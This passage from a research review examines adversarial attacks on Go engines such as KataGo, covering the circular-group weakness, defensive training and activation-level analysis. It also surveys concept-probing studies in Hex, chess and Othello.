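The real error may be smaller than in the example, because each layer has its own weights and may not repeat the same step. It could also begin sooner. If the network adds the clockwise and anticlockwise counts, it starts counting liberties twice once the two messages overlap on the far side of the ring. This takes only about half a circuit, so even a fairly shallow network could make the mistake.

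Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause this problem, because they occur in every game and a few layers can recognise the whole shape. Wu estimated that large rings which aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A network that kept track of the liberties it had already counted would use capacity that improves its play almost nowhere else. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is roughly right.

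### Why miscounted eyes may be easier to find

A network may not pass along literal liberties if Wu is right that it instead tracks fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A ko can make this number fractional. If a researcher found a value of 12 inside the network for a group with three literal liberties, they would have difficulty telling how much of the difference was a mistake.

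Even a clear overcount of a group's liberties might not change the network's judgement. If a group has no eyes and all the groups around it have two eyes, it will die however many liberties it has. Different networks might also respond differently to large liberty counts, since these are rare in training and their meaning depends on the surroundings.

Eyes are simpler than liberties, because a group with two or more eyes is alive almost regardless of what surrounds it. If a network counts a ring's only eye twice, it should predict that the group can never die. Wu's experiments with whole positions suggested that networks misjudge eyes on rings in the same way as liberties.

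Miscounted eyes would also help explain why KataGo misjudges the ring despite its liberty inputs. These inputs mark only chains with three or fewer liberties, and the ring has more than that for much of the fight. Near the end the ring is marked, yet KataGo is often still confident. A living chain with two one-point eyes and no outside liberties also has exactly two liberties, so if the network has counted one eye twice, an input that marks two liberties is consistent with a safe group.

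KataGo's failure therefore rules out only the simplest version of Wu's hypothesis, that the network lacks the literal liberty count of a chain that is nearly out of liberties. The network may still miscount eyes, fighting liberties or the liberties of a group of several chains.

### Breaking the ring

If the ring itself causes the mistake, breaking it should correct KataGo's evaluation. Wu tried this on many positions from the attack, changing the stones so that the group no longer linked back to itself while the inner group stayed surrounded. The misjudgement consistently went away, whether the group's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

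Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by one or two changed or moved stones. The changes completed or broke the circular group but left every group's life-and-death status, every liberty count and the best moves the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently, and a few channels deep in the network also responded differently. Since the liberty counts were identical, a change in the group's actual number of liberties can't explain the difference.

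This is strong evidence that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts anything twice. The network might instead have learned that a solid wall around an area usually belongs to a safe group. Wu's edits count partly against this, because the inner group was still surrounded after the ring was broken. But the wall was no longer solid, and the network could be responding to that.

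Comparing different rings could help distinguish the two explanations. If a network recounts liberties or eyes, its error should be smaller on a longer ring, which allows fewer circuits, and should disappear on a ring with nothing to count. If the network treats walls as safe, these changes should matter much less. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

In one of the adversary's games, KataGo misjudged a ring even though the ring was still missing a stone. This could fit Wu's hypothesis, since a network that judges ordinary groups well must often treat loosely connected stones as belonging together. KataGo might therefore pass a count across the gap as though the ring were complete.

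Other engines make the same mistake. Wu tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent copy of AlphaZero's method), and all four badly misjudged circular groups. The error appears with and without liberty counts as input, since Leela Zero and ELF don't receive them.

The adversary itself did much worse against the other engines, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF. These results are probably weak evidence of how well those engines judge rings. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still modeled KataGo's replies, so it had trouble steering other engines into the right position.

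A person can adapt the attack more easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without computer help. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else ran on a Go server, and later beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Other players have beaten ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt with the same attack.

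### A transformer with the same weakness

All these engines use convolutions, which fits Wu's comparison with a game of telephone. To test whether the mistake requires convolutions, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program based on a vision transformer. Its 16-layer network divides the board into two-by-two squares, uses attention in every layer, and learned only from games against itself. With 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals.

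The original adversary had not trained against the transformer but still won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not appear to shrink as the transformer became stronger.

The transformer also misjudged a ring-shaped group on a small 11×11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials at 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%. Distance is unlikely to explain the mistake, because the board is small and attention can reach all of it in one step. More search fixed this particular error, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

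The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, concludes that convolutions are not the root cause of the weakness. The result shows that a network can have the weakness without convolutions, but it doesn't rule out a similar counting error. Even with attention, whether two distant stones belong to one chain depends on the stones between them. A transformer might also build up partial counts over several layers and count some liberties or eyes twice.

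Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause. A program that only plays against itself faces an opponent with the same strength and blind spots. If neither side knows how to exploit a ring, their games may never expose this misjudgment, and the program can keep a faulty rule however long it trains.

Wu had said before the experiment that the result for a transformer could go either way. In a later reply to the paper, Wu emphasised that a ring can produce many kinds of fight. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or no eye, the group inside may be alive or dead, and the groups outside may have many liberties or few. Self-play covers ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well, but networks don't seem to transfer enough of what they learn to rings. An adversary can then find one of the many remaining gaps and keep exploiting it.

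The two explanations overlap, since both depend on self-play producing too few positions that would correct the mistake. The shortage of examples seems to matter more than self-play itself, because the residual network that Ju and colleagues trained on games between strong amateurs also misjudged circular groups, which are rare in human games too. Their version with attention did considerably better, so a network's design can affect how often it fails, though no design tested so far has removed the weakness.

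### Training against the attack

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with circular groups to start about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu spent hours adding contrasting versions by hand. Some varied a group's number of liberties, and others varied the number of eyes that look false but are real because the group forms a loop, the case Landman had described.

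This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against KataGo without search and none of 50 games at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the same adversary won only 3% of games. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings and won 75%. They started from an earlier adversary, and the extra training took less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo's May 2024 network.

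A more thorough defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits, but the last adversary won most of its games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

| Program under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
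|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no special training | 97% | not reported |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not reported |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, trained for a different length of time, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 doesn't mean KataGo became worse at judging rings. The defences did make some attacks harder. Two other adversaries that weren't used in the nine rounds won 81% and 91% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096.

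One of these two adversaries combined a ring with the older trick of making KataGo fill its own liberties. It led KataGo to link parts of the ring through pairs of stones with a gap between them, normally a very secure connection. When the adversary threatened to cut one of the links, KataGo connected the stones, which used up a liberty it needed, and the adversary captured the whole ring.

These results suggest that KataGo learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. If training had taught it to count each liberty and eye only once, the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside shouldn't have mattered much. Human players find all the variations equally easy. In each one, KataGo could save its group by capturing the inner group in time, since the inner group has few liberties and can't escape.

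Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a network might become secure if researchers could find a wide enough variety of attacks using less computing power.

### The gift attack

Not all of KataGo's surprising failures involve rings. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the December 2023 network won 91% of games at 512 visits with what they call the gift attack. It works as follows:

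1. The adversary sets up a position that tempts KataGo to play a stone it doesn't need to play, so that the adversary can capture two stones.
2. The adversary captures both stones.
3. KataGo needs to take one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid.
4. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

KataGo's input marks moves that the repetition rule currently forbids, but here the ban only takes effect after the gift. Wu found that the network's outputs didn't change with the version of the repetition rule in force, although the version decides the result in these positions. The same shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the rule doesn't matter. The network has probably learned to treat the shape as harmless, even in the rare exceptions.

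The gift attack takes only two or three moves, so a deeper search usually finds the problem. The attack became much less effective above about 1,000 visits. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The gift and circular attacks both rely on situations that self-play rarely explores, but the gift attack does not support the idea of counting around a ring. It also shows that a network can misjudge whether a group is dead because it ignores a rule, even if it counts liberties and eyes correctly.

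### KataGo networks from 2025 and 2026

KataGo has improved since these tests. According to its training site, a strong new 28-block network appeared in March 2026 and a larger 40-block one in April. The 40-block network has the highest reliable rating on the site, and volunteers now use it to generate training games.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the circular attack on any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The 2024 tests used an 18-block network, although the first of the stronger 28-block networks came out that May. The site's ratings don't measure vulnerability to the attack, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which don't use it.

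The newer networks have probably seen many more circular groups. The latest one in the main training run has trained on about 2.9 billion examples produced since KataGo's defensive training began, compared with about 1.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If the share of games with circular groups has stayed similar, it has seen more than twice as many examples from such games. This should protect the newer networks against the attacks in their training data, but the earlier results give little reason to think they could resist an adversary trained specifically against them.

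KataGo's latest major release also supports transformer networks, which are reportedly much stronger for the same amount of compute. The vision transformer's defeats suggest that switching to transformers won't remove the weakness by itself.

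## KataGo's activations on circular groups

Breaking a ring can completely change KataGo's evaluation, so researchers can look for the mistake inside the network by comparing its activations with the ring intact and with it broken. Wang and colleagues did this in an appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, and nobody seems to have come closer to locating a life-and-death error inside a strong Go engine.

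The network studied, called Latest in the paper, was the strongest KataGo network of the time and was run without search. It has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels. Its activations were recorded at 42 layers: the first convolution, each of the 40 blocks, and the end of the tower. Layer 26 is therefore the 25th block.

### Four pairs of boards

If a ring loses one stone, the others stay connected the long way round. A small change can therefore break the ring without splitting the group or changing its liberties. Wang and colleagues made three pairs of boards this way, plus a fourth as a control:

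- **Constructed position.** Few moves are available and the ring is dead. Swapping the colours of two adjacent stones completes or breaks it.
- **Human's game.** One of the researchers played this game against KataGo, and the ring is again dead. Changing the colour of one stone breaks it and changes the score by at most one point.
- **Adversary's game.** The ring is alive and KataGo is winning. Moving one stone to the next point opens a gap, though KataGo could still fill it.
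- **Control.** This pair comes from the same adversary's game, but the ring is already broken on both boards. Moving a stone makes no difference to the ring or to the state of the game.

In every pair, the life-and-death status of the groups and the best next moves stay the same.

KataGo's input also marks the last five moves, which could have confounded the comparison. In the adversary's game, KataGo had just completed the ring with one of the stones that the researchers wanted to vary. They had KataGo play a nearby connecting move instead, so that the last move was the same on both boards. In the control, the stone they moved was the most recent move, so those two boards also differ in their move history. This makes the control slightly stricter, because the network has more differences to respond to.

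Two of these rings are already dead and one is safe, no matter who moves next. The pairs can therefore show how KataGo evaluates a ring, but not whether it would find the move that saves one.

### Nine checkpoints

Wang and colleagues also compared nine KataGo checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, on the same board, the intact ring from the human's game. Latest was in the middle of the series. The last two checkpoints, cp559 and cp580, had trained on some circular positions and judged some of them more accurately.

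Placing Latest in the middle helps separate the effect of this special training from ordinary change. The oldest checkpoint, cp455, comes 1,017 million training steps before Latest, and cp580 comes 1,020 million steps after it. If networks changed at a steady rate, these two should differ from Latest by similar amounts. But cp559 and cp580 differed from Latest substantially more than the other checkpoints did.

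KataGo received little special training on circular groups. Its self-play produced about 142 million training examples between cp535, the last checkpoint without this training, and cp580. If 0.08% of them came from games that started with circular groups, there were about 114,000 such examples.

The comparison would be more convincing if Wang and colleagues had repeated it on ordinary positions. Latest and cp580 might differ just as much on boards with no ring, perhaps because some other training setting had changed.

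*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a language model further on a narrow subject biases its activations strongly enough to reveal the subject. A difference between two KataGo checkpoints may therefore reflect the new training data rather than the mechanism that corrected a mistake. KataGo's extra training was much less narrow, since nearly all its games were still ordinary ones, but comparing the checkpoints on ordinary boards would also help to rule this out.

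### Where the checkpoints diverge

The largest activations in KataGo grow from layer to layer, so the same relative change produces a bigger raw difference in a late layer than in an early one. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the largest activation in the same layer of Latest. Write $a_{m,\ell,k}(p)$ for the activation of checkpoint $m$ in layer $\ell$ and channel $k$ at point $p$, and $L$ for Latest. Their measure is

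$$D_\ell(m)=\frac{\max_{k,p}\,\big|a_{m,\ell,k}(p)-a_{L,\ell,k}(p)\big|}{\max_{k,p}\,\big|a_{L,\ell,k}(p)\big|}.$$

They also used a version that averages over the board before taking the maximum:

$$\bar D_\ell(m)=\frac{\max_k\,\big|\operatorname{mean}_p\,[a_{m,\ell,k}(p)-a_{L,\ell,k}(p)]\big|}{\max_k\,\big|\operatorname{mean}_p\,a_{L,\ell,k}(p)\big|}.$$

The averaged version responds mainly to channels that change over much of the board. A channel that differs by 3.61 at only one point contributes 3.61 to the first numerator but only 0.01 to the second. A channel that differs by 1 everywhere contributes 1 to both.

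By the first measure, the checkpoints hardly differ up to about layer 11. After that, cp580 gradually diverges from the rest, with a pronounced gap around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. By the averaged measure, all the checkpoints look similar up to layer 21, and then cp559 and cp580 both diverge. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on circular positions had little effect on early layers, and that KataGo's misjudgment therefore arises in later ones, perhaps around layer 21.

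Wu's idea that the network counts around the ring might explain why the differences appear so late. Limited reach can't explain it, because KataGo's convolutions already span the board by layer 9. If a message moves one stone per 3×3 convolution, and two in the first layer, it has travelled about $2\ell$ stones by layer $\ell$. In a ring of 40 stones, counts going in opposite directions would meet on the far side at layer 10, and a count would complete a full circuit at layer 20.

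These numbers are close to the layers where the checkpoints diverge, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because other rings have other lengths and information can cross corners diagonally. Comparing rings of different lengths would be a better test, because if the network counts around the ring, the activations for an intact and a broken ring should diverge at a later layer when the ring is longer.

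It's also risky to conclude that the mistake arises where the checkpoints diverge. $D_\ell(m)$ depends on only one of the 92,416 differences in a layer, so it can miss a small change that matters. In Leela Zero, a single channel in the first five blocks accounted for most of the effect of a ladder breaker.

Training can also correct a mistake in a different part of the network from where it arises. Suppose KataGo's early layers count an eye twice. Training could change the later layers so that they ignore that count when a group forms a ring, while the early layers still make the error. The checkpoints would then differ in the later layers, even though the error arises in the early ones.

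### Two channels at layer 26

To see which channels were responsible, Wang and colleagues plotted the differences in every channel at every point of the board. Two or three channels at layer 26 stood out when they compared Latest with cp580. The clearest were M4 and K15 (the names seem to be coordinates in the plot), which both differed across the entire board. A few channels in early layers also differed everywhere, but the differences in those layers were small overall.

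M4 and K15 stood out again when the researchers kept the network fixed and broke the ring:

| Comparison | What changes | M4 and K15 at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Human's game, Latest and cp580 | The network | Strong difference |
| Human's game, Latest only | The ring breaks | Strong difference |
| Constructed position | The ring breaks | Strong difference, opposite sign |
| Adversary's game, living ring | The ring opens | Visible but fainter |
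| Control | A stone moves, ring already broken | Nothing unusual |

Training on circular positions and breaking the ring changed these channels in similar ways. The same two channels are unlikely to have recurred by chance. If each comparison picked two of the 256 channels at random, the second would match the first with a probability of 1 in 32,640. However, the evidence comes from only a few positions, and the researchers judged the differences from plots.

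Although the difference between the intact and broken rings seems to appear suddenly at layer 26, the information that distinguishes them must already have been present at layer 25. Each block computes its output entirely from the layer before it, so if the two boards had identical activations at layer 25, they would also have identical activations at layer 26. The activations at layer 25 were still fairly similar, so the information may have been present as small differences at a few points near the ring.

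Global pooling could have spread those differences over the whole board within one block. Wang and colleagues single out layers at roughly 11, 16, 21 and 26, which are five apart. KataGo's pooling blocks also come at regular intervals, but the researchers don't discuss a connection. Anyone with the network file could easily check whether the two sets of layers coincide.

Wang and colleagues describe M4 and K15 as possibly the channels that the mistake affects most strongly, rather than as its source, because the checkpoints had already diverged several layers earlier.

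### Group status or overall evaluation

KataGo may first detect local features and then combine them into a judgment of the ring's status, carried by M4 and K15. This would fit the late appearance of the difference. But it's odd that one group's status would change a channel everywhere, including in corners the group doesn't touch. If M4 were a territory map like the one in Wu's small network, breaking the ring should change M4 mainly over the ring and the stones and territory whose status depends on the ring.

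A change across the whole board is easier to explain if the channels carry an estimate of who is winning. This estimate isn't tied to any one point, so the network can store it anywhere on the board, as Leela Zero does with its checkerboard patterns. KataGo's value head averages its channels over the board, so a uniform shift would be a convenient way to pass the estimate to it.

This would also explain most of the results. In the constructed position and the human's game, breaking the ring greatly changes many KataGo checkpoints' evaluations, so any channel that carries the evaluation should change too. The same applies to the comparison with cp580 if its special training corrected its evaluation of that position. In the control, neither the ring nor the game changes, so the evaluation should stay much the same.

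Wang and colleagues also found that the sign of the difference depends on whose turn it is, as it would if the difference reflected an estimate of how well the player to move is doing. This is only weak evidence for that interpretation, because KataGo's input labels stones as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, so a signal for a group's status might also change sign with the turn.

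The living ring is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is fainter there because the group is alive regardless of any mistaken inference KataGo makes from the ring. If the channels carry the overall evaluation, the difference could also be fainter because KataGo's evaluation is correct and confident on both boards. KataGo may also have still processed the group partly as a ring after the stone was moved, since the gap could be filled. It has misevaluated another ring that was missing a stone. Testing a living ring with a gap that can't be filled would help separate these explanations.

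The control shows that M4 and K15 don't respond to every small change on the board. To find out whether they respond specifically to rings, researchers would also need changes that affect KataGo's evaluation for ordinary reasons. Two would be easy to make:

- **Kill an ordinary group.** Change one stone so that a large group without a ring loses its second eye.
- **Change the komi.** Komi is the number of points White receives for moving second, and KataGo takes it as an input. In a close game, changing it by a few points can reverse the expected winner without moving a stone.

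If the channels respond to komi, they carry at least some information about the score or the winner. If they respond to the ordinary dead group but not to komi, they are more likely to represent life and death. If they respond only when a ring opens or closes, they may be specific to the vulnerability.

The answer affects how useful the channels could be for detecting mistakes. If M4 encodes the overall evaluation, it would only reflect KataGo's false confidence and give no warning. Wang and colleagues suggest that intervening on these channels could make KataGo more robust. But changing an evaluation channel might only lower the network's confidence in every position, including those it evaluates correctly.

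### What activation patching could show

Du's patching method for Leela Zero could test whether M4 and K15 affect KataGo's play. A researcher would copy the two channels at layer 26 from Latest's run on the broken ring into its run on the intact ring. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

KataGo's separate outputs would make the result more informative. Besides the estimate of who is winning, the researcher could check the predicted owner of each point and the probabilities for the next move. For a dead ring that KataGo wrongly considers safe, the possible results are roughly these:

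| Output | Channels carry the ring's status | Channels carry only the overall evaluation | Later layers don't use the channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated winner | Corrected | Corrected | Unchanged |
| Owner of the ring's points | Changes to the opponent | Little change at the ring in particular | Unchanged |

The estimated winner should change in both of the first two cases, so it can't distinguish them, but the predicted owners could. Fifteen blocks follow layer 26, so later layers have plenty of opportunity to combine a board-wide signal with features of the ring itself.

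Testing how the patch affects KataGo's choice of move would require a new pair of positions, with a ring that one move can save. The adversary's games contain suitable positions. If M4 and K15 carry the ring's status and the policy uses it, the patch should make KataGo more likely to play the saving move. If they carry only the overall evaluation, the patch might make KataGo play more aggressively, as if it were behind, but should not specifically favor the saving move.

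If the patch changed nothing, the channels could still matter, since other channels could carry the same information past layer 26. Copying the channels in the opposite direction, from the intact ring to the broken one, would be a useful check. If M4 and K15 then made Latest wrongly confident about the broken ring, they would be enough to produce the error.

A different patch could show when the information about the ring spreads across the board. The researcher would copy all the channels from the broken-ring run, one layer at a time, but only at points on and next to the ring. In the first layer, this nearly recreates the broken ring, so KataGo's evaluation should change. The patch should lose its effect once other parts of the board carry the information too. The plots suggest that this happens at layer 26, but the patch might show it happening much earlier, in channels that don't stand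 out.

### Later work on circular groups

Wang and colleagues called for further investigation of these channels, but searches found no follow-up. Tseng and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote in 2024 that strong Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. They inferred this from the programs' play, not from their activations.

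In the earlier activation analysis, Latest's activations change consistently when a ring closes, so information that distinguishes an intact ring from a broken one reaches at least layer 26. This information seems to lead to the wrong evaluation. The network may still have no general concept of a ring, because counting an eye twice would also make its activations differ between the two boards.

The nine rounds of defence that Tseng and colleagues ran would suit a follow-up. They started from Latest and trained each version from the one before, so M4 and K15 may have kept the same roles throughout. The adversaries also changed the group inside the ring. The first used a small living group, the second a very large one, the seventh and eighth used ko fights, and the ninth used a small diamond of stones.

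A researcher could test each version of KataGo on all of these rings. If KataGo learned a separate exception for each kind of inner group, training on one kind should correct channels M4 and K15 for that kind but not for the next. If it gradually learned to judge rings in general, the channels should also improve on kinds it hadn't yet encountered. The game results suggest separate exceptions, but they can't show which part of the network failed to generalise.

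Ju and colleagues tested circular groups on their own networks but did not compare hidden layers. KataGo's newer 18-block and 28-block networks have different designs, so their channels may not correspond to M4 and K15. Researchers would have to search each design again, and could then check whether a board-wide difference also appears about 60% of the way through those towers.

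## Whether decodable concepts are used in play: tests in Hex, chess and a Go language model

A network can contain information that never affects its moves. Among Go engines, only Du's ladder experiments on Leela Zero seem to have shown that altering a signal decoded from the network changes its move. Researchers have studied this link more thoroughly in Hex, chess and Othello, where correct labels are easier to compute.

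### Hex: a test of play for every probe

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and whoever joins their own two opposite edges with an unbroken chain wins. Stones stay on the board for the whole game. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, by Lovering, Forde and colleagues, examines a program that learned 9×9 Hex by AlphaZero's method. The program's network has eight fully connected layers instead of convolutions, so it has to learn which cells are neighbours. Black can always win with perfect play, and the program won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size.

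The study covers nine concepts, seven of which help a player connect stones. The simplest is the bridge, two stones that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the stones are effectively connected. The other two concepts describe cells that nobody should fill. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever plays there. A captured cell belongs to a small area where the owner can make any intruding stone useless by replying to it.

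Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept, some with the pattern and others with the same stones scattered, and trained a linear probe on each layer. As a control, they moved every cell's contents to another cell, using the same scrambling on all boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. They then trained new probes to predict the original labels from the network's activations on these boards, and calculated

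$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real boards} - \text{accuracy on scrambled boards}.$$

This control suits linear probes well. A linear probe on the raw board gives each cell its own weight and ignores where the cells lie, so it should do equally well on both sets. Any gap in a deeper layer must therefore come from the network processing real Hex patterns differently. The control would be harder to use in Go because scrambling the stones would often produce chains without liberties, which can't exist on a real board. A probe might then fail only because the network had never received such input.

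Each concept also has a behavioural test. For the seven connecting concepts, the researchers made 100 boards where the program wins if and only if it uses the concept correctly. In a bridge test, for example, White fills one of the two shared cells, and Black must fill the other immediately or White will win.

The tests have to be this strict because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position with three bridges that guaranteed a win, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games. A researcher who only checked whether it completed a bridge would have counted many harmless delays as mistakes.

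By the end of training, the program could use all seven connecting concepts to win. It did worse with dead and captured cells, failing 25% of the tests. In these tests, the program played both sides to the end of the game and passed if neither side filled the useless cell.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* cites this as a case of an agent that encodes which cells are irrelevant and plays there anyway. That description is fair, but the case is weak evidence that the network fails to use information it encodes. Probes were less successful for dead and captured cells than for the other concepts, so the network's information about them may be incomplete. A wasted move also often doesn't change the result, because one side may already be certain to win. That can't explain KataGo's trouble with circular groups, since losing the ring usually loses the game.

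Lovering and colleagues also point out that they didn't check whether the program makes mistakes on the same boards where the probe fails. Average scores don't show this. Suppose a probe misses the dead cell on 25 of 100 boards, and the program fills it on 25. The averages would be the same whether the two sets of boards match exactly or don't overlap at all, but a match would suggest that the program errs when the information is missing.

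### When and where Hex concepts appear

The researchers repeated both kinds of test on checkpoints from throughout training. Play began to improve about halfway through, and the tree search started passing the tests before the network's policy did. The probes began to improve only after that. Even the network's encoding of which cells touch, measured from its first-layer weights, started to improve after the first gains in play.

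This is probably because search can find a forced win by trying out moves, and the policy then learns the concept by imitating the search. The order is somewhat uncertain because there were only about twenty checkpoints, and because the researchers counted a 5% rise as the start of learning in both kinds of test even though the two scales differ. Still, the result suggests that a failed probe is poor evidence that the full program will mishandle a concept.

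Probes did best in the final layers when a pattern was already connected to the board's edges, so that using it would win at once, and in the middle layers when the same pattern stood alone in the middle of the board. Networks with two and four layers gave the same result. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the connected patterns require more information from across the board, or that they matter more directly for the next move.

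If Go networks behave similarly, they may have no single layer where they represent eyes. An eye that currently decides the game might be easiest to decode near the policy head, while an eye in a quiet corner might be easiest to decode in a much earlier layer. A study that mixed the two would find that probe accuracy peaks somewhere in between.

### Mapping chess concepts by layer and training step

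In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed maps of this kind. They trained linear probes on each of the 20 residual blocks of AlphaZero's chess network, at many points over a million training steps. Their labels came from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8 and from 116 concepts they programmed themselves. For each concept, they plotted the probe's score against block and training step.

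Many concepts started to become readable around training step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Some, including threats and material balance, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later layers. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A study that probed only the last layer would miss these concepts.

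McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe rated White too highly, White could take Black's queen. The probe was apparently using information about the coming capture, which Stockfish accounts for in its search rather than in this score. Wu's fighting liberties could cause similarly consistent errors in a probe for literal liberties.

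McGrath and colleagues also point out that it's hard to change one concept without changing others. In chess, for example, a pinned queen can't move without exposing its king to check, so removing the pin changes other features of the position too. The same is true in Go, where filling an eye also removes a liberty.

### How important is a concept that a probe can read?

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether concepts with high probe scores matter most for playing strength. They used Stockfish 15.1, where a small neural network evaluates positions and a separate search chooses the moves. The network has one shared linear layer, followed by one of eight small sub-networks depending on the number of pieces left. They probed it after the second layer, using a million positions from games between people.

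One chess study compared three kinds of probe: a linear one, a set of decision trees, and a neural network with two hidden layers. To see which was most trustworthy, the researchers began with an artificial case where they could tell what information was present. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32, and it reproduced the input with 99.7% accuracy. The reconstruction depends entirely on the 32 numbers, so anything a probe can read from the reconstruction must also be in those numbers.

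The linear probe failed this check. As training went on, it became less accurate at detecting from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen, even though this became easier to read from the reconstruction. The neural probe followed the real trend much better. A linear probe's score can therefore fall because a network is packing information more tightly rather than losing it.

In the main experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a new version of Stockfish's network for each of six concepts, leaving out every training position that contained the concept. They replaced the excluded positions, which made up less than 14% of the data for every concept, with other positions. Each new network then played 9,000 games against the normal one.

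| Positions left out of training | Loss of strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept is deliberately pointless, and leaving it out made no significant difference. The others roughly match what chess books teach. The researchers also estimated the piece values implied by each network's evaluations. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen valued a queen about half a pawn too low, and the one trained without bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop. The changes to the training data therefore had roughly the intended effects.

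Probe accuracy was almost identical for bishop pairs and knight pairs, but never having seen bishop pairs weakened the network twice as much as never having seen knight pairs. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the network that had never seen the concept as on the normal one. This makes sense because a probe can recognise a pair of knights from where the pieces stand, whether or not the network has learned what a pair is worth.

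| Score used to predict the loss | Linear probe: correlation | Linear probe: average error (Elo) | Neural probe: correlation | Neural probe: average error (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the normal network | 0.69 | 9.6 | 0.73 | 8.8 |
| Gain over an untrained network | 0.64 | 10.5 | 0.72 | 8.9 |
| Gain over the network trained without the concept | 0.83 | 5.7 | 0.92 | 3.7 |

Each error comes from predicting one concept's loss with a formula fitted to the other five. Ignoring the probes and predicting the average loss of the other five gives an error of about 10.2 Elo, and using the linear probe's accuracy lowers that by only about half a point.

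With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations for ordinary probe scores fall short of that, and only the comparison with a specially trained network exceeds it. That comparison is of limited use, because anyone who has trained a network without the concept can measure the concept's importance directly by having that network play.

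Pálsson and Björnsson found that subtracting the score of an untrained network didn't help. The random-weight baseline can still be useful for Go, because it measures learning rather than how much a concept is worth in play. It may also be less informative for a shallow network like Stockfish's, where the input is still easy to recover after two layers.

The loss of strength isn't a perfect measure of importance either. It measures what the network gains from training on certain positions, and those positions may also teach it other things. Stockfish's deep search could make up for some of what the evaluation missed.

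Their method wouldn't work for atari or eyes, because nearly every game of Go contains both. It would work much better for large circular groups, which are rare enough to leave out of training. KataGo already provides something like this experiment, since it has checkpoints from before and after Wu added circular groups to its training.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

The next two studies show how a poor choice of labels can hide a concept completely. Othello is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who traps a line of enemy discs between two of their own flips them all. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer only to predict legal moves, using 20 million random games written as lists of moves. They never gave it the board.

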